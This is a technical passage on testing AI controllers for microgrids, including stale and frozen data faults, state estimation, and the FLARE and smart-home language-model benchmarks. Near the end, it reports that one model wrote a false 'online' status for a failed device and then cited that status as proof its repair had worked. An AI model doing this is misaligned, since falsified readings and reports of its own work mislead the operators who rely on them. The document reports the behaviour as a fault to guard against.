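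### Putting operators on the bench

Control rooms already train staff on dispatcher training simulators. *Digital Twin + AI*, by Choi, Jain and Zhang, shows one working from a training copy of the network model, beside the SCADA system with its live measurements. Testers can connect an AI to such a simulator, freeze a reading and time how long the operator takes to notice.

Such practice matters more as automation spreads. Marot, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition*, expect manual intervention to become rare and to be needed mainly when automation fails, and they call for continuous realistic testing and simulator training. But operators in a simulator know that something is likely to go wrong. Long uneventful sessions weaken that expectation but do not remove it, so operators probably react faster in a simulator than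 on an ordinary night shift.

### Why shadow mode leaves out the response

In shadow mode, the AI reads live data and logs the commands it would send, while the existing controller runs the plant. Testers learn how the AI handles the site's real data, including faults that nobody thought to simulate. They can also corrupt the AI's copy of the data without risk to customers.

The grid, however, responds only to the existing controller. Suppose the example microgrid's baseline controller keeps the diesel at 1.0 MW while the AI, in shadow mode, proposes leaving it off. With a 2.0 MW load and 0.8 MW of solar, the battery supplies 0.2 MW. If the plant had followed the AI's proposals, the battery would have supplied 1.2 MW. Even if the battery starts full in both cases, its charge would soon be lower under the AI's proposals than under the baseline controller.

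| Time | Stored energy in the shadow-mode record | Stored energy if the plant had followed the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 3.0 MWh | 3.0 MWh |
| 1 hour | 2.8 MWh | 1.8 MWh |
| 2 hours | 2.6 MWh | 0.6 MWh |
| 2.5 hours | 2.5 MWh | Empty |

By then the log holds 1,800 proposals, nearly all based on a battery level that the AI's own commands would not have produced. A good AI would start the diesel before the battery ran out, but the log doesn't show whether this one would, because the real battery never runs low. Clouds also look harmless, because with the diesel running at 1.0 MW, losing all the solar output raises the battery's load to only 1.0 MW. If the diesel were off, the load would be 2.0 MW, 0.5 MW more than the battery can deliver.

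Analysts can run the logged proposals through a model to estimate what would have happened. This works well for simple energy calculations like these, but it is still simulation and cannot show whether the real diesel generator would have started.

Mistakes can also build on each other once the AI is in control. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) analyses the same problem in robots that researchers score against a fixed record of human behaviour. Such scoring assumes that the robot never drifts into unfamiliar situations and that people do not change their goals in response to it. In the paper's model, each error raises the chance of later errors by a fixed amount k. If the initial error rate is ε₀, and the rate stays below its cap of 1, the expected number of errors in T decisions is

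ε₀ × ((1 + k)ᵀ − 1) / k

whereas a fixed record gives ε₀ × T. With made-up values of ε₀ = 0.001 and k = 0.005, an hour of 720 decisions would bring about 7 errors in live control and 0.7 on the record. A microgrid might behave better than this, since the next measurement often lets a controller correct its last mistake. Shadow mode cannot settle the matter, because no mistake ever reaches the plant.

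Operators, meanwhile, are supervising the old controller, so they never have to catch a bad AI command in time and have no chance to grow complacent about an AI that is nearly always right. An advisory trial fills part of this gap. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* describes GridOptions, which offers operators several plans to choose from. Their reactions to its advice are real, but choosing a plan is a different task from stopping a command that has already been sent.

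### Going live for two hours

ERCOT recently took a large control system through this last step. Its new dispatch software, RTC+B, is not AI either, but moving from watching its output to following it raised the same problem. ERCOT (2025) first had power companies submit test offers and check new telemetry. It then ran the software in open loop, which it defines as a test where the new system dispatches no physical resources. It planned to follow this with two or three closed-loop tests, each lasting two to four hours.

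The first live test took place on 11 September 2025. For two hours, ERCOT's control room and every company with power plants or batteries on the system had to follow the new software's instructions. ERCOT issued these every five minutes for dispatch and every four seconds for frequency control. It had confirmed that earlier trials met its criteria for going ahead. The live test depended on whether plants could follow the instructions, which no open-loop run could establish. Operators had a published handbook, and ERCOT held three workshops for them and their IT staff. A second live test was due on 30 October, and the software entered service on 5 December. Grid Status' *RTC+B, 60 Days Later in ERCOT* (2026) describes the start in the real-time market as smooth.

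Australia builds formal stops into the commissioning of new power plants. The *Commissioning Guideline* (2026) from AEMO, the country's energy market operator, includes checkpoint and hold point tests among its test categories. The plant's owner must send AEMO and the network company a report when it completes each hold point, and test logs at the end of each day of testing.

A first live trial on the example microgrid could borrow this arrangement. The AI might start with permission to vary diesel output only between 1.0 and 1.5 MW. Within that range, the battery could cover a total loss of solar output even if the AI chose badly. The trial would stop after two hours, or immediately if the operator overrode the AI or the frequency left an agreed band. Nobody would widen the limits before reviewing the logs. Even a faultless trial would not test severe weather or rare combinations of faults,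 and the number of runs needed to support a safety claim is a separate statistical question.

### ERIGrid's way of describing a test

Real and simulated parts can be combined in so many ways that two laboratories can easily run different tests under the same name. ERIGrid, a European project that linked energy laboratories, developed a written method to prevent this. *ERIGrid Holistic Test Description for Validating Cyber-Physical Energy Systems* (Heussen, Steinbrink and colleagues, 2019) asks testers to state separately the system under test, the functions under test, the purpose of the investigation and the object under investigation, which is the part of the system they want to judge.

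For the example microgrid, the system under test would contain the AI, baseline controller, battery, diesel generator, solar panels, meters, communication links and operator. The object under investigation might be only the AI. The function would be scheduling the generator so that the battery never has to supply more than 1.5 MW.

The purpose of a test determines what counts as a result. Verification has a numerical pass mark, such as no disconnected customers when the solar meter freezes before a one-minute cloud. Validation relies on expert judgement, such as experienced operators deciding whether the override screen is fit for use. Characterisation measures something without a pass mark, such as how long operators take to notice the frozen meter. Testers who confuse the three can report a measured reaction time as a pass.

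Heussen and colleagues also describe a test separately from the laboratory that runs it. A test case sets out the aim, a test specification fixes the design and measurements, and an experiment specification says how a particular bench carries them out. The same test specification can therefore be used first in simulation and later on real hardware. They admit that the paperwork can feel excessive for a simple test, and they did not formalise how to evaluate the results. The follow-on project, ERIGrid 2.0, added more detailed descriptions of control functions and better reporting methods.

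### Dispatch and transitions under IEEE 2030.8

IEEE's *Standard for the Testing of Microgrid Controllers*, numbered 2030.8, gives laboratories a common starting point. IEEE published the current edition in 2018 and approved work on a replacement in March 2026. The standard concentrates on dispatch and transition, two functions that every microgrid controller needs. Dispatch sets the output of generators, batteries and controllable loads, both with and without a main-grid connection. Transition covers planned disconnection, sudden disconnection after a grid fault, and reconnection.

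For each test, engineers specify the initial conditions, the event that starts the test and the measurements that decide the result. In *Analysis of the applicability of the IEEE 2030.8 standard*, Jimeno, Merino and colleagues (2021) applied this procedure, together with ERIGrid's method, to a laboratory microgrid in Spain. The microgrid had two real 50 kW converters acting as generators, real load banks and a connection either to the public grid or to a programmable power source. In a typical dispatch test, they switched on the largest available load while the microgrid was isolated. Both converters raised their output at once, and the controller brought the frequency back to within 0.01 Hz of 50 Hz in a few seconds.

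Twelve of the fifteen tests passed. In two of the failures, the controller did not detect that a converter had tripped, so it could not restore the scheduled power flow in one test or the frequency in the other. In the third, the testers switched off the simulated main grid, but the connecting breaker stayed closed and the controller kept following its old power schedule. On a real network, that could have endangered people repairing a line they believed to be dead. The team already knew that the controller lacked automatic disconnection, but testing each converter alone would miss faults like the undetected trips.

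None of the fifteen starting events involved false or missing measurements, and no test required an operator to override the controller. Testers of supervised AI-assisted control therefore have to add both. A 2026 specification in the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Microgrids* series comes somewhat closer, with hardware-in-the-loop tests that include alarms, blocking mistaken operations, starting from a blackout and an end-to-end trial before commissioning.

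### The Bronzeville campaign

Xie, Singh and colleagues (2024) give one of the fuller accounts of such a campaign in *Controller Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Microgrid Controller for a Microgrid System*. They tested a commercial Siemens controller, running on real hardware, against a simulation of the Bronzeville microgrid in Chicago, including its batteries, solar panels, generator and customers. The simulator recalculated the electrical state every 200 microseconds and exchanged data with the controller over DNP3, a standard utility protocol, using 147 numerical measurements, 26 numerical set-points, 28 switching commands and 26 status signals.

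| Situation | Planned length | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated, generator on, batteries off | 24 hours | All critical load served; solar off around noon in summer because the generator had a minimum output |
| Isolated, restarted from a blackout, generator off | 24 hours | Ran for 11.74 hours |
| Isolated, with changing load and sunshine | 30 minutes | Frequency within 0.18% of 60 Hz |
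| Isolated, voltage too high | 30 minutes | Stable; no figures |
| Sudden disconnection after a grid fault | 5 minutes | Stable; no figures |
| Reconnection to the main grid | 5 minutes | Breaker set to close once the two sides were within 30 V, 0.05 Hz and 0.05 radians |

In the run without the generator, the batteries started at 80% charge at 7 a.m. After 10.91 hours one of them disconnected and the frequency fell below 58.7 Hz, which cut off three of the four critical loads. The rest of the microgrid shut down at 6:44 p.m. Xie and colleagues report that the controller served 93.68% of the critical load, or 13,203 of 14,094 kWh, but that figure covers only the time before the shutdown. In their baseline run, the critical load needed 31,406 kWh over the full 24 hours, so the microgrid supplied about 42% of it. The controller may still have made good use of the energy it had, but the published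 percentage doesn't show how long customers would have been without power.

The account also shows why ERIGrid's method requires written test conditions. For the frequency test, the list of cases specifies high load and little sun, but the description of the results gives low load and plenty of sun, so another laboratory would not know which conditions to repeat.

Xie and colleagues injected no data faults, did not measure operators' performance and did not describe the controller as AI. Their tests closely follow EPRI's *Utility Microgrid Controller Test Plan* (2023), which assumes that engineers have already validated each component separately. A later report from the same project, EPRI's *Laboratory Evaluation of Commercial Utility Microgrid Controller Test Results*, mentions both strengths and gaps in a commercial controller's performance. Facilities specifically for testing AI are in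 development. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, the AI-EFFECT project is developing a near-realistic model for comparing AI with conventional grid control.

### A bench for the example microgrid

A useful bench for the example microgrid would have the real AI, baseline controller, diesel controller, communication links and operator's desk. A real-time simulator would model the customers, solar panels, battery and diesel engine. Engineers could later replace the simulated battery inverter with a real one.

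| Signal or action | Where to record it | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True load, solar output, battery power, stored energy and diesel output | Simulator | Every 0.1 seconds |
| Voltage and current waveforms | Simulator | 10,000 times a second around each event |
| Readings received, with time stamps and quality flags | AI, baseline controller and operator's screen | Every message |
| Set-points proposed, sent and accepted | AI, command link and diesel controller | Every message |
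| Which controller is in charge | Every controller and the screen | Every change |
| Alarms appearing and acknowledged | Operator's screen | Every event |
| Displays opened, manual starts and stops, overrides, return of control to the AI | Operator's desk, with video and sound | Every action |

Recording the same quantity in several places helps testers locate a fault. If the true solar output is 0.3 MW, the AI received 0.8 MW and the screen showed 0.3 MW, the error is on the AI's own data path. The fast waveform recording is based on a finding by Jimeno and colleagues that the standard's suggested four samples per cycle were too few for accurate voltage or harmonic values. They cited a German guideline that requires at least 10,000 samples a second.

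All the devices need a common clock. Heussen and colleagues list synchronisation and time-stamping among the difficulties of mixed test benches, and a small timing error can reverse a test's verdict. Suppose the operator starts the diesel 6 seconds before the one-minute cloud, when 7.5 seconds are needed, and the desk's clock is 2 seconds slow. The log then records the start as 8 seconds before the cloud, which looks early enough even though the battery ran short. Testers should measure each clock's offset before and after every run, and discard any run in which the simulator fell behind real time.

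Testers should record the operator's actions in as much detail as the electrical signals. A log entry reading "override" does not show whether the operator had seen the alarm, tried another button first or telephoned a colleague, so the testers should also interview the operator straight after the run. They should match every manual start with the AI's next set-point. If that set-point cancels the start, a log without both entries could make it look as if the operator had never pressed the button.

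## Missing, stale and wrong data

Neither the fifteen laboratory tests in Spain nor the Bronzeville campaign gave the controller a false reading. Sorting faults by what the controller receives, rather than by cause, helps testers choose which ones to inject. A cut cable, a crashed gateway and a jammed sensor can all leave the same number repeating, and the AI will respond identically to all of them. The cause matters later, when someone has to repair the fault.

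| Fault | What reaches the controller | Example in the microgrid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap | Nothing, or a substitute such as zero | The solar meter's link fails and the AI reads 0 MW |
| Delay | A correct value from an earlier moment | The load reading predates the start of a large pump |
| Frozen value | The same number at every scan | The charge stays at 50% while the battery discharges |
| Noise | Values scattered around the true one | Steady solar output of 0.7 MW appears as anything from 0.6 to 0.8 MW |
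| Bias or drift | A constant or slowly growing error | The load meter reads 5% low, giving 1.9 MW instead of 2.0 MW |
| Wrong switch position | A false picture of what is connected | The diesel generator's breaker appears closed but is open |
| Conflicting reports | Readings that cannot all be true | The battery reports 1.2 MW, but the other meters imply 0.6 MW |

The direction of an error can matter more than its size. If a broken link makes the solar reading drop to zero at noon, the AI wastes some fuel by starting the diesel generator. If the load reading drops to zero, the AI may shut down a generator that customers need.

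Delayed readings do the most harm when conditions are changing. During the one-minute cloud, solar output falls by 0.8 MW in 60 seconds, so a reading that is 15 seconds old is 0.2 MW too high. The battery has only 0.3 MW to spare. On a clear afternoon the same delay would make almost no difference, so a delay test run in steady weather would be too easy to pass.

### Checks on one reading at a time

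The simplest check for stale data rejects a reading if its time stamp is too old. For an AI that acts every 5 seconds, the limit might be 10 seconds. The check works only if the meter or the equipment beside it adds the time stamp. If the control centre stamps messages as they arrive, a late reading looks new.

A range check rejects impossible values. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) gives the example of negative voltage magnitudes, which software can easily remove before further analysis. A rate check rejects changes that are faster than the equipment could make. Its limits must be generous, because real emergencies also cause sudden changes. If the check discards a real 0.5 MW drop in solar output, the AI will keep using the old value during the emergency.

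Averaging several readings reduces noise but adds delay. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) measured this in a simulated building with 20 ventilated zones, using simple threshold rules with no AI or operator. A controller using raw carbon dioxide readings made a different decision from one using the true values 2.59% of the time. Taking the median of the last three readings raised this to 6.31%, probably because the median lags behind a changing value.

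Air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed, even when Saad Saoud made the sensors drift eight times faster than normal. Carbon dioxide builds up slowly in a room, so a fan that starts 15 minutes late does little harm. A similar delay can do much more harm when a battery is close to its power limit. Testers should therefore record both how often bad data changed a command and how those changes affected equipment and customers.

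### The frozen reading of January 2019

A frozen reading disturbed the grid frequency of continental Europe for almost two days in January 2019. According to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019), a communication line near the German–Austrian border failed at 13:25 on 9 January. The equipment sent a new value only when a reading changed, so a failed communication line looked the same as a steady power flow. The conventional automatic controller at TenneT, one of Germany's transmission operators, kept using the last value it had received, 723 MW of exports over four power lines.

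German wind output then fell from 34 GW to 4 GW, and the flow on the four lines reversed until Germany was importing up to 330 MW. The controller calculated a surplus of up to 1,000 MW that did not exist and lowered generation to remove it. Frequency across the continent was about 0.03 Hz low on average. At 21:02 on 10 January, this shortfall coincided with one of the frequency dips common when power schedules change on the hour. Frequency reached 49.808 Hz, and an automatic scheme in France disconnected about 1,700 MW of industrial load.

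TenneT's staff had already checked the controller's readings, including the faulty one, at 17:00 that day. Each reading had two values as a safeguard, but the faulty reading's values agreed because equipment had copied both from the same frozen reading. At 23:00 the staff telephoned neighbouring operators to compare flows, and these matched too, because TenneT's figures for the comparison came from other meters, which were working. Its state estimator also used those meters and had the right flows. Staff found the error the next morning by comparing the controller's inputs with the other measurements, and corrected it at 09:37, 44 hours after the line failed.

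The same thing could happen if the AI and the operator's screen take their data from different sources. The operator would see correct values and have no reason to doubt the AI's. An integrated test should therefore freeze a reading first for the AI alone, then for both the AI and the operator, and compare how long detection takes.

ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* (2021) lists the checks that grid operators adopted or recommended afterwards. The first and second values must come from different sources over different communication paths. An alarm sounds if a cross-border reading stays nearly constant for, say, a minute. Software compares each reading with the state estimator's value and checks that the flows into and out of a substation sum to zero.

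Operators also agreed on an alarm that needs no power-flow readings. Clocks that count the grid's cycles run slow when frequency is low, and the alarm sounds if they gain or lose 6 seconds within four hours. At a steady 0.03 Hz below normal, the clocks lose 6 seconds in 2.8 hours. In 2019 the coordinators noticed nothing for nearly 21 hours. The error grew gradually, so the new alarm would have taken more than 2.8 hours to detect it.

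### Checking readings against one another

A state estimator can catch errors that look reasonable one reading at a time. It treats the measurements as

z = h(x) + e

where, as before, z holds the readings and h(x) the model's predictions for grid state x. The new term, e, holds the measurement errors. Once the estimator has minimised J, the weighted sum of squares, what remains unexplained for each reading is its residual, rᵢ = zᵢ − hᵢ(x̂), where x̂ is the best estimate.

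If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with the stated typical sizes, the minimum value of J follows a chi-square distribution. The shape of the distribution depends on the number of spare measurements, m − n, where m is the number of readings and n the number of unknowns. The software raises an alarm if this minimum exceeds a limit that good data would rarely exceed.

The short line with a meter at each end has two readings and one unknown, the flow, so m − n = 1. The limit that good data exceed 5% of the time is then 3.84. The earlier readings of 100 and 104 MW had a best estimate of 100.8 MW, which gives

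J = (100 − 100.8)² / 1² + (104 − 100.8)² / 2² = 3.2

The readings pass. If the second meter reads 110 MW instead, the best estimate moves to 102 MW and J rises to 20, so something is clearly wrong.

To find out which reading is at fault, software divides each residual by its own expected spread. The squares of those spreads lie on the diagonal of the matrix

Ω = R − H(HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹Hᵀ

where R contains the meters' error variances σᵢ² and H describes how each predicted reading changes with the state. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) gives the usual procedure. The software removes the reading with the largest normalised residual if it exceeds a threshold, then estimates again until no reading exceeds it. *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) uses a threshold of 3.

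For the readings of 100 and 110 MW, both normalised residuals are 4.47 in size, so the test detects an error but does not show which meter is wrong. Suppose a backup meter at the first end, with a typical error of 1 MW, reads 101 MW. The normalised residuals are then 2.1 for the 100 MW reading, 0.7 for the 101 MW reading and 4.5 for the 110 MW reading. The software removes the 110 MW reading, and the other two give an estimate of 100.5 MW with a J of only 0.5.

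Raising the limit reduces false alarms but lets larger errors through. An estimator that runs every five minutes produces 288 results a day, so a 5% false-alarm rate would mean about 14 false alarms a day. The percentages also depend on the bell-curve assumption, which frozen readings and miswired meters do not satisfy. According to *Machine Learning Assisted Bad Data Detection for High-throughput Substation Communication* (2023), repeated estimation is slow for systems that exchange messages at high rates. An AI that acts on raw readings every few seconds may therefore send many commands before the estimator next checks the data.

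### Errors that leave no trace

Residuals can be nonzero only when there are more readings than unknowns. If the line has a single meter, the estimate equals the meter's reading, so the residual and J are both zero. A J of zero may therefore mean that there was nothing to check the reading against. On a large grid, one area can have no spare measurements while the rest has plenty, and each lost meter makes this more likely.

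When a disaster destroys many sensors, utilities must choose which to restore first. *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026) describes trials on simulated 30-node and 57-node grids in which an optimisation program made this choice and a language model explained it to the operator. This keeps the model from inventing a repair plan, but a clear explanation does not replace the measurements still missing.

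Errors that agree are harder to handle. The three readings of 100, 101 and 110 MW could also arise if the true flow were 110 MW and a faulty instrument transformer, shared by both meters at the first end, made them read about 9% low. The software would then remove the only correct reading and report 100.5 MW with an excellent fit. More meters help only if they do not share equipment, as TenneT found with its two copies of one reading.

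*SOCP Convex Relaxation-Based Simultaneous State Estimation and Bad Data Identification* (2018) simulated a three-node grid with two bad readings. The normalised-residual test found both when their errors conflicted but neither when they agreed. A method that estimated the state and searched for bad readings at the same time found both readings in each case. But no calculation can recover the true state if every available reading fits the same wrong one.

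A wrong switch position corrupts the model h(x) rather than a reading. *pandapower* (2017), a paper on open-source software for modelling grids, points out that the chi-square test can also reveal a network model that does not fit the data. The test doesn't show whether the error is in a meter reading or a switch position, and software that assumes a bad meter may remove good readings one after another. MISO's analysts had this kind of problem in 2003, when the estimator lacked the correct status of two lines.

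Standard estimators compare readings from a single moment and do not use earlier results, so a frozen reading remains consistent with the others until grid conditions change. After freezing a reading, testers need to change the load or generation before they check the residuals, because the frozen reading will not show up in them until then.

### The frozen charge reading

In the example microgrid, suppose the battery's charge reading freezes at 50% while the battery goes on supplying 1.2 MW. Forty-five minutes later the true charge is 20%. The microgrid's rules keep the last 10% as a reserve. With a capacity of 3 MWh, the AI calculates

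(0.50 − 0.10) × 3 MWh / 1.2 MW = 1 hour

of supply before the battery reaches the reserve. The true figure is

(0.20 − 0.10) × 3 MWh / 1.2 MW = 15 minutes.

The AI's estimate of the remaining supply also never falls. The AI recalculates it every 5 seconds from the same 50% value, so the result is always one hour. The battery actually reaches its reserve after 15 minutes and is empty after 30. An AI that starts the diesel only when the calculated time runs short would never start it. Because the battery also holds the frequency steady, the microgrid would probably shut down when the battery is empty.

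Most of the usual checks miss this fault.

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Age | Passes if the gateway puts a new time stamp on the old value |
| Range | Passes, since 50% is a possible charge |
| Rate of change | Passes, since the reading never jumps |
| Power balance | Passes, since 0.8 MW of solar and 1.2 MW from the battery meet the 2.0 MW load |
| Unchanged value | Alarm, if the time limit suits the battery's power |
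| Energy count | Alarm after 4.5 minutes with a tolerance of 3 percentage points |

The power balance is a small state estimator. It has four readings (load, solar, diesel and battery power) and one equation linking them, so one measurement is redundant. It can detect an error in any of the four readings but cannot identify which one is wrong. Stored energy is not in the equation, so the balance cannot detect errors in it.

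An alarm for unchanged values can go off falsely if its time limit is too short. At 1.2 MW the charge falls by one percentage point every 90 seconds, so a one-minute limit would cause false alarms if the display shows whole percentages. A three-minute limit would work at that power, but it would cause false alarms at 0.2 MW, when each point takes 9 minutes.

An energy count avoids this by adding up the energy the battery has supplied since the last trusted charge reading. At 1.2 MW, the calculated charge falls by 3 points in 4.5 minutes, while the reported charge stays at 50%. The alarm sounds when the true charge is 47%, leaving over 55 minutes of supply above the reserve. The battery's power reading must not come through the frozen gateway. If it does, software can instead calculate the battery's power from the load, solar and diesel readings.

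The count also drifts. A power meter that reads 2% high adds an error of 0.8 points an hour at this output, so the error would exceed the 3-point tolerance in under four hours. The count then has to be reset, but the battery's own charge figure is also an estimate. *Optimal Battery Bidding under Decision-Dependent State-of-Charge Uncertainties* (2026) explains that the battery management system calculates it from current and voltage. In lithium iron phosphate batteries, a common type, the voltage barely changes between roughly 15–20% and 90% charge, so errors build up in that range. The system can correct them only when the battery is nearly full or nearly empty. A battery that spends weeks in the middle of its range could therefore report the wrong charge even when every sensor and link is working.

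On the test bench, engineers should freeze the charge reading at several true charge levels, including once while the battery is idle. The most useful result is how many minutes of real supply remain when the software or the operator detects the fault. They should also note whether the operator's screen shows the same frozen 50%, because if it does, watching the screen more closely will not help the operator detect the fault.

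### FLARE: language models restoring a feeder

*FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026), a benchmark released in October 2026, tested how well language models restore power when grid reports are incomplete or wrong. In each case, protection had already isolated a fault on a feeder, a local line that supplies homes and businesses, and the model had to reconnect customers by operating switches. It could request SCADA readings, counts of customer calls and fault-indicator readings, or send a simulated crew to inspect a location, which took 45 minutes.

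The load and generation data came from measured German time series, but the networks, faults, reports and switching were all simulated, and no operator took part. The main set contained 800 cases, each presented under five observation settings with the physical situation unchanged.

| Setting | Nodes with SCADA readings | False / missed customer calls | Fault-indicator errors | Age label on SCADA data |
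| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% | 0 minutes |
| Sparse | 35% | 5% / 10% | 5% | 5 minutes |
| Noisy | 35% | 20% / 25% | 20% | 10 minutes |
| Stale | 35% | 20% / 25% | 20% | 45 minutes |
| Conflicting | 25% | 30% / 30% | 30% | 30 minutes |

Subrahmanyam and Choudhary scored each attempt, or episode, by the electricity that customers went without over four hours, giving more weight to commercial and industrial customers. They converted this cost to a regret score:

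R = (C − C*) / (C⁰ − C*)

C is the cost of the model's actions, C* is the lowest cost that a search with full information found, and C⁰ is the cost of doing nothing. If doing nothing costs 100, the best plan costs 40 and the model's actions cost 46, then R is 6/60, or 0.1. R is capped at 1, so a model that did worse than doing nothing would score the same as one that did nothing.

All five were small models with downloadable weights, much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The table gives each model's mean regret across all settings and for each setting.

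| Model | All settings | Clean | Sparse | Noisy | Stale | Conflicting | 95th percentile, all settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.124 | 0.065 | 0.131 | 0.138 | 0.129 | 0.158 | 1.000 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.088 | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.969 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 0.148 | 0.102 | 0.139 | 0.161 | 0.164 | 0.172 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.082 | 0.060 | 0.084 | 0.089 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.814 |
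| Qwen 2.5-14B | 0.111 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.108 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.873 |

Every model did worse with degraded reports, but the averages don't show how uneven the results were. Median regret was zero for all five, so at least half of the episodes matched the best known plan. In the worst 5%, regret was at least 0.814 for Qwen 7B, the best model, and the full 1.000 for Llama and Qwen 3B. An operator might watch such a system for a week and see only good decisions.

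Conventional methods did better than the language models in the noisy setting. An idealised version of the standard fault-restoration software scored 0.054 (lower is better), and a simple rule that always took the best immediate step scored 0.060. The best language model scored 0.089. Better data did not reliably help the models. When Subrahmanyam and Choudhary showed them the true state of the grid, mean regret fell by about 0.03 for Llama and Qwen 14B, barely changed for Mistral and Qwen 7B, and rose by 0.045 for Qwen 3B.

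In the "stale" setting, the simulator generated measurements from the current state of the grid but labelled them 45 minutes old. Error rates were the same as in the noisy setting, so comparing the two settings shows how the models responded to the label. Regret rose by 0.016 for Qwen 14B, fell by 0.009 for Llama and changed by 0.003 or less for the others. The comparison does not show how the models would respond to readings that really were 45 minutes old. The "conflicting" setting is similarly limited because it combined fewer readings with more errors but did not force any two reports to disagree.

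FLARE also had a guard, a separate check that rejects an unsafe command before it reaches equipment. Before FLARE closed a switch to connect a section without power to another supply, the guard calculated the resulting power flows and rejected the action if it would overload a line, push voltage out of range, create a loop or energise the fault. Across all 78,750 episodes, including extra tests with changed networks and loads, the guard rejected 15,706 actions and let no unsafe action through. Replaying the rejected actions showed that 15,142 of them (96.4%) would have caused a physical violation, most often an overload.

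That result depends on the guard having access to the true state of the simulated grid, which no control room has. The models received only the degraded reports. A real guard has to use measurements and estimates, possibly the same ones that misled the AI. In the example microgrid, a guard might block any command to stop the diesel when the charge is below 25%. If the reading were frozen at 50% while the true charge was 20%, the guard would allow the command. FLARE therefore supports having a guard, but a fair test would give the guard faulty data too.

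### Learned controllers and newer models

Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, tested the effect of more accurate load data on controllers that learn by trial and error. They trained five controllers on a simulated grid with 36 substations and one large battery, then stopped the learning. They ran each controller with an uncorrected load forecast, with a forecast that a filter had corrected using noisy measurements, and with the true loads. The filter kept 50 slightly different estimates of the loads, updated them with the forecast, and adjusted them towards each new measurement.

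Under normal conditions, every run lasted the full 3,000 five-minute steps, about ten days, whichever data the controllers received. When Hu and colleagues made the swings in load 40% larger, 45 of 50 runs lasted to the end with the uncorrected forecast, compared with 48 with the filter and 49 with the true loads. The 50 runs shared only ten load patterns, so the difference in survival is weak evidence. However, the filter raised the controllers' overall score in nine of the ten patterns.

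How the controller managed the battery made a larger difference. A simple rule that matched generation to the current load lasted 679 steps on average with the uncorrected forecast and 2,106 with the true loads. When Hu and colleagues changed the rule to steer the battery gently back towards half full, it lasted all 3,000 steps with the true loads. The learned controllers also had an incentive to keep the battery near the middle, which probably explains why they tolerated poor forecasts so well. But all the controllers received the correct charge throughout, so the experiment doesn't cover the fault that would do the most damage in the example microgrid.

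Random faults are also a fairly mild test. In the 14-node trial described earlier, *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* also used a program that had learned which disturbances reduced the AI's performance most and when to apply them. Survival time fell below 30% of its undisturbed level, compared with about 95% when there was a 20% chance of a new random fault at each step. The random faults set a reading to zero one time in five and otherwise scaled it by a random factor, and they lasted half an hour on average. According to *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026), most studies of robust voltage control use random disturbances, so their results may well be too optimistic. Even without an attacker, the worst fault will eventually occur at a bad moment on a system that runs for years.

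Stronger language models have done well on other grid tasks. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026) had six models simulate grid disturbances and rank the most dangerous ones, in ten sessions each. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reliably finished and identified the same critical cases. Every session used the same inputs, so this agreement shows that the models were consistent but doesn't show how they cope with bad measurements.

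*Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) comes closer to testing the handling of bad data. It put nine language models in charge of a home during a power cut, using real home-automation software and simulated devices, with no human participants. When power returned, devices came back in their old state, switched off, reset, with a wrong setting or not at all. With the original instructions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repaired 96% of the faults, Qwen 3.8-27B repaired 94% and GPT-5 nano repaired 20%. During the outage, GPT-5 mini correctly reported the status of 99% of devices, compared with 39% for GPT-5 nano.

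GPT-5 mini also created a data fault. A smart plug for a television had not reconnected after the power cut. The model sent a message that changed the plug's recorded status to "online", then used that status as evidence that the repair had worked. Other models relied on their own earlier notes when the device history contained the right answer.

A battery controller with the same access as a harmless television plug could overwrite a charge reading. Designers can prevent this by denying the AI permission to write to measurement channels. Testers should attempt such a write from the AI's own account and judge every repair by the simulator's true state instead of the displayed status.

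## Fallback to a simpler controller

The diesel generator still needs to be controlled when a data check raises an alarm or the AI stops responding. A fallback is the predefined change to a simpler or safer way of operating then. The system can hold its last command, send a fixed default, hand over to the baseline controller, or disconnect equipment. Each option works in some conditions but can cause a blackout in others.

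| Fallback | When it works | When it is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the last command | The fault lasts seconds and conditions are steady | The diesel was off and the battery is running down |
| Fixed default | One setting leaves hours of margin | The fault outlasts the margin, or the default takes effect too late |
| Baseline controller | It has good data and a safe starting point | It reads the same wrong value as the AI |
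| Disconnect or shut down | Other equipment can carry the load | The rest of the grid depends on the unit |

### Four fallbacks on the example microgrid

Suppose the AI stops while the diesel is off and the half-full battery is supplying 1.2 MW. Holding the last command keeps the diesel off. In steady sun, the battery reaches its 10% reserve after an hour, and the one-minute cloud would push it past its power limit much sooner. If the AI had stopped with the diesel at 2.5 MW, the battery would be full after 69 minutes, and nothing could absorb the surplus. Holding is reasonable when only a message or two is lost, since 10 seconds at 1.2 MW uses about 0.1% of the battery's capacity.

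A fixed default might start the diesel and run it at 1.5 MW. The battery would then absorb 0.3 MW in full sun and supply 0.5 MW with no sun. From half full, it would fill in five hours or fall to its reserve in 2.4 hours, which gives an operator time to take over. But if the fault is a frozen charge reading and the true charge has already fallen to 20%, the battery would reach its reserve in 36 minutes without sun.

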